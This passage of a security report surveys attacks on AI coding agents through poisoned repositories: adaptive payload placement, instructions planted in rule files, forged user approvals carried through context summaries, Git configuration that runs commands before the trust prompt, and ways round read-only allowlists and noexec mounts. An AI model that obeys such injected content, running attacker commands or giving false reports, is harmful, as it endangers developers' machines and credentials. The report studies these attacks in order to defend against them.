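An attacker can find out what code an agent is likely to run before planting a payload. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this. The system first gives the target agent an ordinary task in a clean repository and records which parts of the code its commands reach. Another model then ranks those places by how suspicious they would look to a reviewer, and the system plants the payload in one of the least suspicious. If the agent detects the payload, the system uses the agent's stated reasons to improve the disguise and tries again.

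The researchers tested four agents, each with one model, and four kinds of harm. Overall, attacks succeeded in 75.0 percent of cases against a DeepSeek agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 73.8 percent against OpenClaw with GLM-5.2, 73.1 percent against Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna, and 64.7 percent against Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Across all four agents, the success rate was 56 percent for sending out data, 55 percent for destroying files, 79 percent for tampering with information, and 96 percent for planting a backdoor in the project's code.

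These are success rates after repeated attempts on each repository. The system made 3,855 trials to produce 384 successful repositories, or about ten for each success. The rates therefore describe what a persistent attacker can achieve, and a single attempt is much less likely to succeed.

Payloads succeed far more often when they are carefully prepared. On the DeepSeek agent, a simpler method that put the payload in a random place and tried only once to disguise it succeeded in sending out data in 2.9 percent of cases and never destroyed files. The full system succeeded in 76.5 percent of cases for sending out data and 44.1 percent for destroying files. A test that uses only crude, randomly placed payloads could make an agent look safe when it isn't.

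Yang and colleagues then replayed the successful repositories on other combinations of harness and model. This is closer to what happens when someone downloads a poisoned library, because the attacker developed the attack on one agent and cannot adjust it for another. Excluding the combinations on which the attacks were developed, the success rate over the 384 repositories ranged from 25.5 percent for Claude Code with Opus 5 to 64.3 percent for Codex with GPT-5.6 Terra. Changing the model within a harness moved the average rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing the harness around a model moved it by at most 9.1 points. The attacks succeeded about half as often on GLM-5.3 as on the older GLM-5.2, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro was no safer than V4-Flash.

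### Instructions in rule files

The experiments so far mostly hid code in places where the agent would run it. Liu and colleagues put instructions in a file of coding rules and measured success rates of 41 to 84 percent. They tested Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot 1.102 with models that included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates were similar across five codebases in several programming languages.

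A rule file gives an attacker an advantage over a README, because the user is presumed to have chosen the rules. The AI Now Institute suspects that Claude Code and Codex are similarly lenient with their own instruction files, even when a stranger wrote them. That would make such files an attractive place for a payload, but neither study tested the same instruction in both kinds of file, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

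### When a summary loses track of who wrote what

During a long session, an agent can also start treating an attacker's text as if it came from the user. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session approaches that limit, the harness has a model summarise it and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested whether the summary preserves the difference between what the user wrote and what the agent read.

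Some harnesses join the conversation into one long text before summarising it, with a written label before each message showing who sent it. These harnesses do not neutralise similar labels inside files and web pages, so an attacker can write a line that looks like a message from the user, such as one approving a certain command in advance. The summariser then records that line as the user's wish. Ye and colleagues found that models confuse roles internally, but here the harness has erased the roles before the model receives the text.

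Dabirsiaghi planted the same forged approval in conversations for nine harnesses, with 15 trials each across three models. Five of the harnesses (pi, opencode, Aider, OpenHands and Cline) flatten the conversation into text, and their summaries attributed the approval to the user in 87 to 100 percent of trials. The other four (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue) keep each message's role in a separate field, and their summaries never made this error. The forged label was the main cause. In a separate test of pi's summariser, the attack succeeded 87 percent of the time with the label and 6 percent with the same words but no label.

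A false approval in the summary does not always lead to execution. Dabirsiaghi gave summaries from pi to a simple test agent that could run commands without permission. The agent ran the attacker's command in five of five trials when the conversation was about 26,000 tokens long, and in two of five at about 263,000 tokens. Results with a genuine approval from the user matched those with the forged one at each length, so the longer conversation made the agent equally more cautious about both. With no approval, the agent never ran the command.

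The samples are very small, so two successes in five trials are compatible with a true rate from about 5 to 85 percent. Dabirsiaghi also ran the complete attack in the actual pi program, which has no permission prompts, and the agent ran the command about half the time. It never did so in paired sessions that lacked only the forged line. Failures often occurred because the agent had already inspected the downloaded files and rejected them, and the summary preserved that judgement too. A more alarming payload, which tried to steal credentials, never ran in the live tests.

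Approval classifiers that rely on the user's messages to decide what the user has authorised need the harness to identify correctly which messages came from the user. Dabirsiaghi did not test Claude Code, so there is no evidence here that its classifier can be fooled this way, but a harness that restores a forged line as a user message would undermine any classifier built on the same principle. A harness can prevent this fairly simply by keeping the roles in separate fields or by neutralising false labels before flattening the text.

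### Which rates can be compared

The studies count different events as successes, so a higher percentage in one study does not mean its agent is more vulnerable.

| Study | Agents and models | What counts as a success | Sample | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Planted code sends out a secret in one run | 1,920 runs | 8.6% to 45.5%, depending on the task |
| Yang and colleagues, tailored attacks | Four agents, each with one model | Any of several attempts on a repository works | 536 cases | 64.7% to 75.0%, depending on the agent |
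| Yang and colleagues, replayed attacks | The same harnesses with other models | A finished repository works on a different combination | 384 repositories per combination | 25.5% to 64.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Cursor and GitHub Copilot, 2025 versions | The assistant carries out a planted instruction | 314 payloads | 41% to 84% |
| Dabirsiaghi, summaries | Nine harnesses, three models | The summary attributes a forged approval to the user | 15 trials per harness | 87% to 100% in five harnesses, 0% in four |
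| Dabirsiaghi, execution | A test agent using pi's summaries | The agent runs the attacker's command | 5 trials per length | 5 of 5 at 26,000 tokens, 2 of 5 at 263,000 |

Comparisons within a study are much more reliable than comparisons across studies. Zhu and colleagues' figures show that the same agent is at greater risk when running tests than when fixing bugs. Yang and colleagues' replays show that the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness, at least for their attacks. Dabirsiaghi's summaries show a clear difference between two ways of storing a conversation, even with only 15 trials per harness.

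Codex's rate is 45.5 percent in one study and 73.1 percent in another, but this does not show that Codex became more vulnerable, because the models differ and the higher figure allows the attacker several attempts. Trajectory Labs reported no successes in 720 attempts, compared with 25.5 percent for Opus 5 in the replays. That difference does not measure the effect of auto mode, because one test sent instructions through a browser and the other hid code in a repository.

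The single-run rates from Zhu and colleagues and the replay rates from Yang and colleagues are the closest estimates of the risk to a developer who gives an agent a stranger's repository once. The replay rates probably overstate the danger of an average poisoned repository, since the replays include only repositories that had already worked on some agent, but a serious attacker would also choose repositories that had worked. Even at the lowest single-run rate, 8.6 percent, the payload would run on about nine machines if a hundred developers each gave such an agent the same poisoned library.

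## When tools run repository content automatically

In a coding agent, both the model and the harness can start programs. The harness does so according to fixed rules, often while the agent is starting up and before the model has received a request. A stricter prompt or a more careful model does not prevent this, so the agent would still be unsafe even if its model recognised every piece of hostile code and refused to run it.

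### What an agent does at startup

When a developer starts a coding agent in a project folder, the agent typically goes through six steps. The details vary by product, and it matters a great deal whether the agent queries Git before or after it asks for trust.

| Step | What happens | How repository content can name a program |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The folder opens | The harness or editor looks for the tools it needs, such as Git | A program in the folder has the name of one of those tools |
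| 2. Git query | The harness runs Git to find the current branch and the changed files | A Git setting contains a command |
| 3. Trust request | The harness asks whether the user trusts the folder | It should have no way to do so before the user answers |
| 4. Settings load | The harness reads the project's own settings | A hook contains a command, or a setting changes where the system looks for programs |
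| 5. Tool servers start | The harness starts local programs that offer the model extra tools | The project's settings say which program to start |
| 6. First prompt | The user types a request and the model begins work | A hook can run when the prompt arrives, and the model can now choose commands |

The user can give or refuse consent only at step 3. Anything that runs earlier runs without consent, and all the project settings that take effect later depend on that one decision.

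### Programs that start before the user answers

The simplest case needs only a file with the right name. The Hacker News' *Cursor Flaw Lets Malicious Cloned Repositories Trigger Windows Code Execution* (2026) reports that when the code editor Cursor opens a project on Windows, it looks for Git in several places, including the project folder. If that folder contains a program with Git's file name, Cursor runs it with the user's privileges, and does so repeatedly while the project is open. The security firm Mindgard demonstrated this with a renamed copy of the Windows calculator, which kept opening new windows.

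Mindgard reported the flaw in December 2025 and published it in July 2026, when Cursor still had no patch. Mindgard last tested Cursor in April 2026, on version 3.2.16, so its tests don't establish whether the version current in July was affected. Cursor responded by pointing to Workspace Trust, its form of the trust request.

Another Cursor flaw let a cloned repository run commands before the user was asked to trust it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that the commands ran through the worktree feature of Cursor's command-line agent. A worktree is a separate working copy of a project, meant here to keep the agent away from the developer's own copy. The commands ran outside the sandbox even if the user had switched it on. Manifold Security found the flaw and reported it on 20 July 2026. Cursor fixed the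 early execution within three days, then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory.

### GitSpawn

On 1 September 2026, Manifold published a larger set of findings under the name GitSpawn. It had found eight ways, across seven coding agents, for a repository's Git configuration to run a command through the agent.

The findings rely on a feature meant to make Git faster. To report which files have changed, Git normally checks the files on disk, which is slow in a very large project. A setting in the project's Git configuration can instead name a helper program that tracks changes. When a user or another program requests the project's status, Git starts the helper and uses its output. Git does not check that the command in that setting is really a file monitor, so an attacker can put any command there.

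The harness requests the project's status from Git in the background, because the model works better when given the current branch and recent changes. Although this request is only meant to retrieve information, Git also reads the configuration that came with the folder and runs whatever command it finds there. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), that command runs as the user, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt.

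An approval step for the model's commands can't catch this, because the model hasn't issued a command. Even a person who reviewed the harness's command would see only a routine status check.

When the attacker's command ran depended on the tool. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, it could run before the user accepted the trust request. In Qwen Code, it ran before the user had logged in, and in Grok Build, it ran at the first keystroke. In goose, it ran only after the user started a code review, but before goose contacted the model.

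The security firm Sonar had previously reported the same weakness in Claude Code, and in November 2025 Anthropic stopped the program from querying Git status before the user had accepted the folder. Manifold found the early query again in a version from June 2026. A programmer may have moved it forward to speed up startup, since a harness needs the project's status for its first prompt and a status check looks harmless. Visual Studio Code and the JetBrains editors had both fixed similar ways around their trust requests about five years earlier.

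### Why an ordinary clone does not carry the attack

An important limitation of GitSpawn is that cloning a project does not copy the stranger's Git settings. Git keeps the settings for each copy of a project in a hidden folder called `.git`, along with the project's history. When a developer clones the project, Git downloads the history and the tracked files, which are the ones the project's authors publish, such as source code, documentation and shared editor settings. It then creates a new `.git` folder with its own settings.

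The attack therefore needs a folder that arrives with its `.git` folder already inside. *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*, a post by grith, which sells a security tool for agents, quotes Manifold's examples of how this can happen: a shared zip file, a shared drive, a synchronised folder or a USB stick. Fetching later changes from a hostile server does not enable the attack.

This rules out the usual way of getting an open-source library, but many others remain. A job applicant may receive a coding exercise as an archive, and a customer may send a support engineer a copy of a failing project. Agents can also unpack attachments themselves.

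The protection depends on Git creating the new folder correctly. Help Net Security's *Git fixes six vulnerabilities, including code execution during recursive clones* (2026) reports an exception from November 2026. A recursive clone also downloads any projects nested inside the main one. Because Git mishandled extremely long file paths, a malicious project could make a nested project use attacker-supplied configuration, and code could then run during the clone. Git 2.56.1 and updates to several older series fix this bug, whereas the setting behind GitSpawn works as Git's developers intended.

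A clone does copy all tracked files. The fake Git program that Cursor ran was a tracked file, and so are the agent settings that take effect after the trust request.

### Which agents have a fix

Published summaries disagree about which agents were still vulnerable. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* lists Codex as still exploitable, but OpenAI's own vulnerability records, which should take precedence, list fixed versions. The table follows The Hacker News, which drew on Manifold's retests of 1 September 2026 and the vendors' records.

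| Agent | Status on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, startup query | Fixed by version 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, `ultrareview` command | Still vulnerable in version 2.1.252 |
| Codex command-line program | Fixed in version 0.131.0 |
| Cursor | Fixed |
| goose | Fixed in version 1.44.0 |
| Grok Build | Still vulnerable in version 1.0.13 |
| Hermes Agent | Still vulnerable in version 0.21.0 |
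| Qwen Code | Still vulnerable in version 0.22.3 |

GitSpawn has no single severity score. When Manifold published, only the goose finding had been scored, at 7.0 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) 4.0, the bottom of the "high" band. It would be a mistake to apply that score to another agent whose command runs earlier or more often.

Anthropic may since have closed Claude Code's second path. grith searched the program files of versions 2.1.263 to 2.1.266 and found text for switching off the helper setting when Claude Code calls Git. This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic added the protection, but it doesn't establish that every call uses it. Codex contained no such text even though OpenAI had fixed the reported flaw, so its absence doesn't show that an agent is vulnerable.

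Switching the helper setting off for each call stops this particular attack. grith tested a harmless payload on Git 2.43.0, and it ran both under the default settings and with an optional protection that Git introduced in 2022. That protection covers repositories hidden inside another project, and the test used an ordinary one. The payload failed when the caller switched the helper setting off.

The remaining problem is Git's other settings that name commands. GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) describes a desktop Git program for people who work with coding agents. Its developers had blocked four ways for a repository to start a command but left open another, which a comment in their own code mentioned. An attacker could use it to run code when a developer only viewed the changes in a file. A fixed list of forbidden settings could not block it, because Git chooses the relevant setting separately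 for each file, under a name that the repository's author makes up. The developers released a fix, but GitLab found similar weaknesses in several widely used agents and observes that each agent's developers tend to block only the route used in its last incident.

GitLab recommends that harness developers override every relevant setting on every call, or avoid the Git features that transform files. A harness could also wait for the user's answer before running Git at all, so that a malicious Git configuration would at least have no effect on users who said no.

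### Programs that start after the user says yes

Once the user trusts the folder, the harness loads the project's settings, which can run an attacker's program without exploiting any flaw in the harness. Datadog Security Labs tested this on a Mac in August 2026 using the two routes described earlier, a tool server in Codex 0.143.0 and a changed program search list in Claude Code 2.1.185. In both tests, the project's program ran before the researchers had typed a prompt, without a model response or command approval.

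OpenAI had recently made hooks in Codex safer. Version 0.122.0 stopped Codex from loading hooks from untrusted projects, version 0.129.0 began to skip a hook until the user had reviewed its exact definition, and version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup. The researchers then looked for a way to get the same result without a hook. They found that a tool server needed only the user's general decision to trust the project, even though its definition also names a program and its arguments.

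Carefully reviewing the hooks could leave a user slightly worse off, because someone who has just rejected a suspicious hook may well assume that nothing else in the project can start a program.

In the Claude Code test, the repository's substitute for Git recorded that it had run, then passed the request to the real Git, so Claude Code received Git's usual output and the session continued normally. A failed Git query might have made a developer suspicious, but an attacker can easily avoid causing one.

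Datadog Security Labs provides a search for common settings that make tools run repository content automatically, but warns that a clean result does not prove a project safe. A setting can point to a file that points to another, and an attacker needs only one route that the reviewer missed. Datadog also suggests watching for interpreters and shells that an agent starts from inside the project folder, especially before the first prompt. This will produce false alarms because legitimate tool servers behave the same way.

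### Services that have nobody to ask

A trust request needs a person to answer it, but many agents run unattended. Companies use them on continuous-integration servers, which automatically build and test each proposed change. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes a weakness in which a cloned repository could run code outside any sandbox after a developer pressed a single key. On a continuous-integration server, the code could run without any keypress.

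CodeRabbit, a commercial AI code review service, shows how much damage this can do. It comments on pull requests, which are proposals to merge new code into a project. Besides consulting a model, it runs linters, programs that check source code for errors and poor style. Anyone who could open a pull request could choose the files these linters processed.

Researchers at Kudelski Security took control of CodeRabbit's servers through a pull request. According to ReversingLabs, they included a dummy Ruby file so that CodeRabbit would run RuboCop, a Ruby linter, on it. RuboCop takes its configuration from the project it checks, and that configuration can name additional Ruby files to load, so the submitted code determined what the linter ran. Someone who had asked CodeRabbit only for comments on a change would have had no reason to think they were running the project.

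In *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, Amiet (2025) reports that the researchers ran code on CodeRabbit's production servers and obtained its secret keys, which gave them read and write access to a million repositories, including private ones. They could also have accessed the company's database. The keys were accessible because the linter ran on a machine that held them, even though it needed none of them to check a Ruby file.

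CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* says that RuboCop was running outside the sandbox, contrary to the company's normal practice. The company says it fixed the problem within hours of the report on 24 January 2025 and found no evidence of any other unauthorised access. It had therefore already recognised that its tools might run hostile code, but running one tool outside the sandbox was enough to defeat the precaution.

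Taking away the model's command line would have made no difference, because the service ran the linter automatically.

### Attacks in real use

Criminals have used automatic execution for some time. The fake recruiters of the Contagious Interview campaign relied on a task that a code editor ran automatically. Datadog Security Labs also cite three malicious packages that installed Claude Code hooks, and these hooks ran whenever a developer reopened an affected project.

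Attackers then used the same method in self-spreading malware. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes a commit (a recorded set of changes) that an attacker pushed to mantine-datatable and four related repositories in June. The commit was titled as a dependency update but changed no dependencies. It added a 4.3-megabyte program and settings to start it through Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, Visual Studio Code and the project's test command. These were all in tracked files, so an ordinary clone included them.

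The attacker provided five triggers, so they did not have to know which tool a victim used. The settings are small and the formats are public, so supporting another agent takes little work.

It is harder to say how many machines were infected this way. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that Miasma and a related worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, exploited the configuration files of coding assistants. The first wave compromised more than 170 packages, and OpenAI confirmed that attackers had compromised two employees' devices and stolen some credentials. But the worms also spread through infected packages, and these figures do not separate out the victims whose coding agent started the malware. The reported attacks show that attackers consider agent configuration worth using, but not that it is their most effective route.

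### The dispute over project trust

Security researchers and vendors disagree about whether this behaviour is a fault, though they largely agree about what the products do. Plaskett's paper for NCC Group distinguishes vulnerabilities from behaviour that vendors intend, and vendors generally consider it intended when the configuration of a folder the user has accepted launches a script. By that standard, the GitSpawn cases that ran before the user answered were vulnerabilities, while Datadog's tests showed the products working as designed.

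In practice, vendors do not always follow this distinction. Cursor closed the worktree report as having no security impact, although the commands ran before the trust request. In its record for the Codex flaw, OpenAI objects that Git's helper ran outside the sandbox and without an approval prompt, but a tool server in a trusted project also starts without command approval and is not covered by Codex's sandbox. The most likely reason for the different treatment is that a tool server is an explicit way to start a program, while users do not expect a status check to start one.

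Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* challenges the vendors' position on different grounds. In its scenario, a developer accepts a harmless project. Months later, someone changes the project's configuration so that a tool server with the same name runs a different command. The developer downloads the latest changes and starts the agent, which runs the new command without asking again. The attacker might be a new contributor or someone using a colleague's stolen password. In Codex, project settings can also affect the sandbox and the approval rules, so a later change can weaken the controls that should contain the command.

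Mindgard reported this behaviour in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI in February 2026, and all three vendors declined to treat it as a vulnerability. According to Mindgard, Anthropic replied that trusting a workspace includes trusting its contents as they change, and that users should rely on normal practices such as code review. OpenAI added that frequent approval requests would tire people out, especially if several tools asked about the same change. Google said its product worked as intended.

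The vendors have a point about responsibility within a team. Anyone who can change a project's agent settings can usually also change its tests or build scripts, which the developer will probably run anyway. A new approval for tool servers would not stop malicious code in those files. Anthropic's finding that people accept well over 90 percent of permission prompts also supports OpenAI's worry that users will tire of approval prompts.

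Mindgard replies that users who see the trust request aren't told they are accepting every future change by every future contributor. It also doubts that code review would catch a one-word change to a settings file in a forty-file pull request, especially if the reviewer doesn't know that the word determines which program runs. On prompt fatigue, it argues that these settings rarely change, so a typical user would see no extra prompts in an ordinary week. Mindgard offers no measurements, but the claim is plausible for a settled project, and a rare prompt that shows one changed line gives the user more information than a general question about a folder.

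Other products have adopted something similar. Cursor used to tie approval of a tool server to the server's name, so an attacker could replace the command behind an approved name. After researchers reported this in 2025, Cursor treated it as a vulnerability and released a fix within thirteen days. Visual Studio Code prompts the user to confirm again when a tool server's configuration changes. These examples strongly suggest that the control is practical, whatever its value.

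Mindgard proposes storing a fingerprint of the configuration, and of every file it refers to, when the user accepts the folder. If a fingerprint differs at the next start, the agent would show what changed and who changed it, and wait for a new approval. Including the files that the configuration refers to is essential, since the hook review in Codex leaves them out. It is also the hardest part, because a script can call other scripts or download a program, and Datadog's altered search list changed what a familiar command did without naming any file.

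Re-approval would do little against the downloaded library in this report's threat model, because the library can be malicious the first time the developer opens it. The developer would have to judge its configuration correctly on first sight, while security researchers are still finding new ways to abuse the configuration formats.

Datadog Security Labs favours opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that holds no sensitive credentials, and Mindgard's advice on the Cursor flaw also favours a disposable environment. The other option is to refuse to trust the project, but Mindgard notes that an agent then typically falls back to a limited read-only mode or does not work as expected. Where the read-only mode works, it suits a review well, provided that the harness did not query Git before the user refused.

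## No-execution policies: four ways to forbid running code

Premise 2 holds that a no-execution policy ensures that nothing the agent can reach runs the payload. Whether that is true depends on who enforces the policy. From weakest to strongest, an operator can:

1. tell the model not to run anything, which leaves enforcement to the model;
2. write permission rules, which the harness checks before it carries out a command;
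3. remove every tool that can start a program, so that the harness has no way to carry out such a request;
4. have the kernel refuse when the agent's processes try to start a program.

This comparison assumes that the attacker has used the library under review to mislead the model completely, so that the model issues whatever tool call the attacker wants. Each policy fails to prevent whatever the model can still do under it.

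### An instruction to the model

If the policy is only an instruction, a fully misled model can do everything its tools allow. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, explicit security rules led to more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks.

The instruction is still worth writing, because a model can run the library by accident even when nobody has misled it. For example, it might list the tests without accounting for the fact that this imports the test files, and the instruction can include that fact. An instruction can also make distinctions that are hard to write as a rule about commands, such as "use our own formatter on these files, but run nothing that came with them".

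### Why allowlists of "read-only" commands fail

Under permission rules, the harness decides whether a command runs, instead of the model. It compares each requested command with a list before passing it to the shell. Claude Code's rules can deny a command, allow it or require the user's approval. Plaskett explains that the harness checks the denials first, so a denial always overrides the other rules. A list of forbidden commands is a poor way to prevent execution, because the library's author can give a program any name. Operators therefore tend to use an allowlist of commands that only read, such as those that print a file, search a folder or show a project's history.

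A fully misled model can still run any command on that list with any arguments. The rule checks the command's name, but the arguments, environment variables and configuration files determine what the program does. Many inspection programs can write their results to a file or run another program to do part of the work. Their designers had no reason to leave these features out, since a person typing the command could already write files and start programs.

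Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, measured how much this matters in eight coding agents. Li gave each command to the agent's unmodified checker, and separately ran the command in an isolated container while recording which programs started and which files changed. In one set, 55 commands used documented features of ordinary inspection programs to write a file or start another program. Continue allowed 9 of them, Mistral Vibe 20, and the other six agents between 39 and 47. Mistral Vibe's developers had written special checks for 15 programs, which evidently helped but still missed more than a third of the commands.

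The checker can also misread the command line. It parses the text to find the commands in it, and then the shell parses the same text again. If the two results differ, the shell may run a command that the checker did not check. Li found such a mismatch in a parsing library that both Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe use. Such flaws are common. Li counted 171 public security advisories about bypassing shell approval between July 2025 and October 2026, 113 of them about OpenClaw. Plaskett writes that many of the reported vulnerabilities in Claude Code's command tools let supposedly read-only commands write files or run programs.

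Li then tested the complete products with two models. Prohibited effects occurred in all 16 combinations of agent and model, and in 14 of these the operator had configured rules that should have prevented them. Most of these trials tested whether the harness would stop a bad command, so they provide little evidence of how often a stranger's file would cause the model to issue one. In a smaller test with two agents, Li put the instructions in a README, and 12 of 18 attempts succeeded.

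An allowlist can weaken another control. In the version of Codex that Li tested, a command that matched an allow rule ran without the read-only sandbox the user had selected. That sandbox, tested on its own, had prevented lasting file changes in all 55 cases. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) proposes that the harness should decide refusals first and that no later step should be able to turn a refusal into permission, which would rule out part of this problem. Joshi built a harness called Crewroom and acknowledges that it does not yet decide every refusal first.

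### Can a better allowlist work?

Stricter checking does not necessarily help. In Li's comparison, Codex's checker did not approve 23 percent of the 161 harmless read-only commands, the highest share of any checker, but it allowed 39 of the 55 harmful commands. It applied strict rules to the form of a command but checked the arguments leniently.

Joshi recommends that the harness read each command in two ways: a narrow reading for approvals, which covers only forms it understands exactly, and a broad reading for refusals, which catches anything possibly dangerous. Commands that fall between the two go to the user. This is sensible, but Joshi found that Crewroom does not yet meet the standard for approvals either.

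Li's alternative, ShellPlan, describes what each program may do with its arguments. For 20 common utilities, it lists the permitted options and the number of files each may take, and it sends everything else to the user. It also starts the approved program directly, so no shell interprets the text a second time. ShellPlan admitted none of 4,174 attack cases under read-only rules and held back about 7 percent of the harmless commands. The argument descriptions were essential, since an earlier prototype without them allowed 32 of the 55 commands that defeated the other checkers.

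Li designed both ShellPlan and the tests, so the perfect score needs independent confirmation. But the approach is promising for commands that really only read. An ordinary allowlist does much worse. In Li's test of complete agents, it reduced successful attacks only from 62 to 56 out of 90.

Describing the arguments of a build tool or test runner cannot make it safe in the same way, because these tools exist to run code that the project supplies. ShellPlan's guarantee excludes them. An operator who allowlists such a tool has permitted the library to run.

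### The compiler that may read a secret file

Roy (2026) encountered the same difficulty while trying to protect files from being read. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* describes a fluid-flow simulation program that includes confidential scientific models. The coding agent, Claude Code, has to build the program to check its changes, so the compiler needs to read the model files. But the agent must not read them, because whatever it reads leaves the machine in its transcript.

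Roy listed fifteen ways for the agent to get at a protected file and compared four mechanisms: the container, the harness's permission rules, its sandbox and a written instruction. The container blocked none of them, since the files had to be inside it for the build. The instruction stated the rule in full but enforced nothing. The other two mechanisms covered different routes:

| What stops the route | Number of routes | Examples |
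|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 | Printing the file, encoding it as text |
| Sandbox only | 7 | Reading it from a Python program, or through a link with another name |
| Permission rules only | 1 | The harness's own file reader |
| Neither | 5 | The compiler, a permitted build step, the project's Git history, a tool server, a hook |

The rules let the agent ask for a build by naming a target, an entry in the project's build file. The permission rule checks only the target's name, so if the instructions under that entry print the secret file, the build prints it and the agent reads the output. The compiler is just as hard to restrict, because it can print a source file instead of compiling it, and the sandbox has to let it open the file either way.

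Most of the table is inferred from the configuration and the vendor's documentation. Roy tried only two of the fifteen routes, and the harness refused both. Nobody else checked the classification. The counts describe one installation and shouldn't be read as success rates, but the explanation for the gap applies more widely. None of the enforcing mechanisms could distinguish the compiler reading a file for a build from the compiler reading it for the agent. A ban on running the library has the same problem if the agent may still start a build, because the rule cannot distinguish the operator's build instructions from the attacker's.

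Roy also recorded how one list of forbidden commands grew. Over five weeks, it went from 14 rules to 586, and from 10 distinct command names to 145. The list still had gaps even after Roy had stopped finding new commands. The last revision added no new names, but it added 30 rules, which extended the bans on 15 commands from a protected folder to a protected file that the script generating the list had missed.

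The rules also blocked harmless commands in normal use. Over seven weeks they refused 64 requests. In 54 of these, the request joined several commands together and only one matched a rule, but the harness refused them all.

### Removing the tools that start programs

A harness can give the model a file reader and a search tool but no shell. If the model requests a command anyway, the harness has no way to run it, whatever the wording. This is a far stronger defense against chosen execution than an allowlist, because nobody has to predict what a command will do.

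Removing the shell does not make the agent harmless. A fully misled model can still use every remaining tool, perhaps to write code that a developer runs later or to send data out in a web address, and it can always give the developer a false report. None of these actions runs the payload during the review.

The operator must also check for tools other than the shell that can run commands. A tool server may offer one under an unfamiliar name, or the agent may be able to start another agent that has a shell. Tools can also appear during a session if the harness accepts new ones from the project's files. Joshi's rule for such extensions is that nothing in a folder may run or grant permissions until the user trusts the folder, and that permissions from a project's files should never apply when the agent runs unattended.

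The main drawback of forbidding execution is that the agent cannot test its conclusions. It can read a suspicious function and explain what it appears to do, but it can't run the tests to find out whether a suspected bug is real. This seems acceptable for a first look at an unknown library. It is a much bigger drawback for an agent that has to repair the library, since repairing software usually involves running it.

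### The `noexec` mount option

The kernel can enforce a ban on running code even if the agent has a shell. The best-known option is `noexec`, which an operator can set when mounting a filesystem. It does not stop everything on the mount from running, though people often assume it does.

Take this harmless script, saved as `hello.sh` on a mount at `/review`:

```
#!/bin/sh
echo "hello from the library"
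```

Without `noexec`, a user can start the script by typing `/review/hello.sh`, provided the file is marked as executable. With `noexec`, the kernel blocks this and the shell reports "Permission denied". But typing `sh /review/hello.sh` still prints the greeting, because the program the kernel starts is `sh`, which is stored on the ordinary system disk. `sh` then reads the script as a text file and carries out its commands, so the kernel never executes a file on the mount.

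The same is true of Python, build tools and any other interpreter stored elsewhere. Most of the carriers described earlier need an interpreter, so `noexec` alone does not stop them.

The option does more against compiled programs. The kernel blocks them from starting directly and from loading machine code from the mount into memory, so Python packages with compiled parts fail to load too. In the Friendly Fire attack, an agent could still have run `security.sh` by passing it to a shell, but the script would have failed to start the malicious program from the same mount. An agent that is good at fixing errors might then copy the program to another folder and try again. The option is useful against compiled payloads only if every folder the agent can write to also has it.

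### A way for interpreters to ask the kernel

Linux developers have tried to close the interpreter gap. Since version 6.14 of the kernel, an interpreter can open a script and check whether the kernel would allow that file to be executed directly. Linus Torvalds merged the change on 23 January 2025 (*History log of /linux/Documentation/userspace-api/check_exec.rst*). The aim, according to Salaün (2024) in *Script execution control*, is for `./script.sh` and `sh script.sh` to have the same result. In a draft from July 2024, Salaün explains that the check takes a mount's `noexec` option into account. If `sh` made the check and enforced the result, it would refuse to run the greeting script.

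By default, however, interpreters carry on as before whatever the kernel answers. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024), a process has two settings that tell an interpreter when to enforce the restrictions:

- The first tells the interpreter to refuse any script file that fails the kernel's check.
- The second tells it to refuse commands that arrive without a file, such as a line of Python typed on the command line. Commands that arrive through an open file or a pipe must pass the kernel's check.

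A container or sandbox can turn these settings on and lock them. An operator with an AI agent needs both, because with only the first, a misled model could read the script and pass its text to the interpreter as a typed command. The Linux kernel documentation recommends the first setting alone for users who are trusted and "not fooled", but prompt injection can fool an agent.

The larger limitation is that the feature works only if the interpreter supports it. The kernel only reports whether a file may be executed, and it can't force a program to request that check or act on the result. Slides from the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference list Python, Perl, Bash and the standard C library among the software that needs changes, and Salaün links to a proof of concept for Python. An operator should test each interpreter on the machine before relying on this feature. Build tools are a further problem,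 because their developers would also have to make them check build files.

A script could also be changed after an interpreter checks it but before the interpreter reads it. When the kernel executes a script directly, it stops other programs from changing the file while it runs, but an interpreter that checks a file and then reads it gets no such protection. *Add O_DENY_WRITE*, an August 2025 proposal to complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK, would let interpreters block such changes. A file that nobody can write to does not have this problem.

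### Refusing to start any program

A simpler rule forbids a process from starting any program. On Linux, a running program starts another in two steps. It first makes a copy of itself, and the copy then replaces itself with the new program. Each step requires a request to the kernel, called a system call. A system-call filter is a small set of rules that the kernel applies to every system call a process makes. A filter can block the second step regardless of the new program's name or arguments. It also applies to any copies the process makes, and none of them can remove it.

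The filter has to take effect after the file reader starts but before it opens any of the library's files. If the harness applied the filter earlier, the kernel would block the reader from starting too. The reader therefore usually loads everything it needs and then applies the filter to itself.

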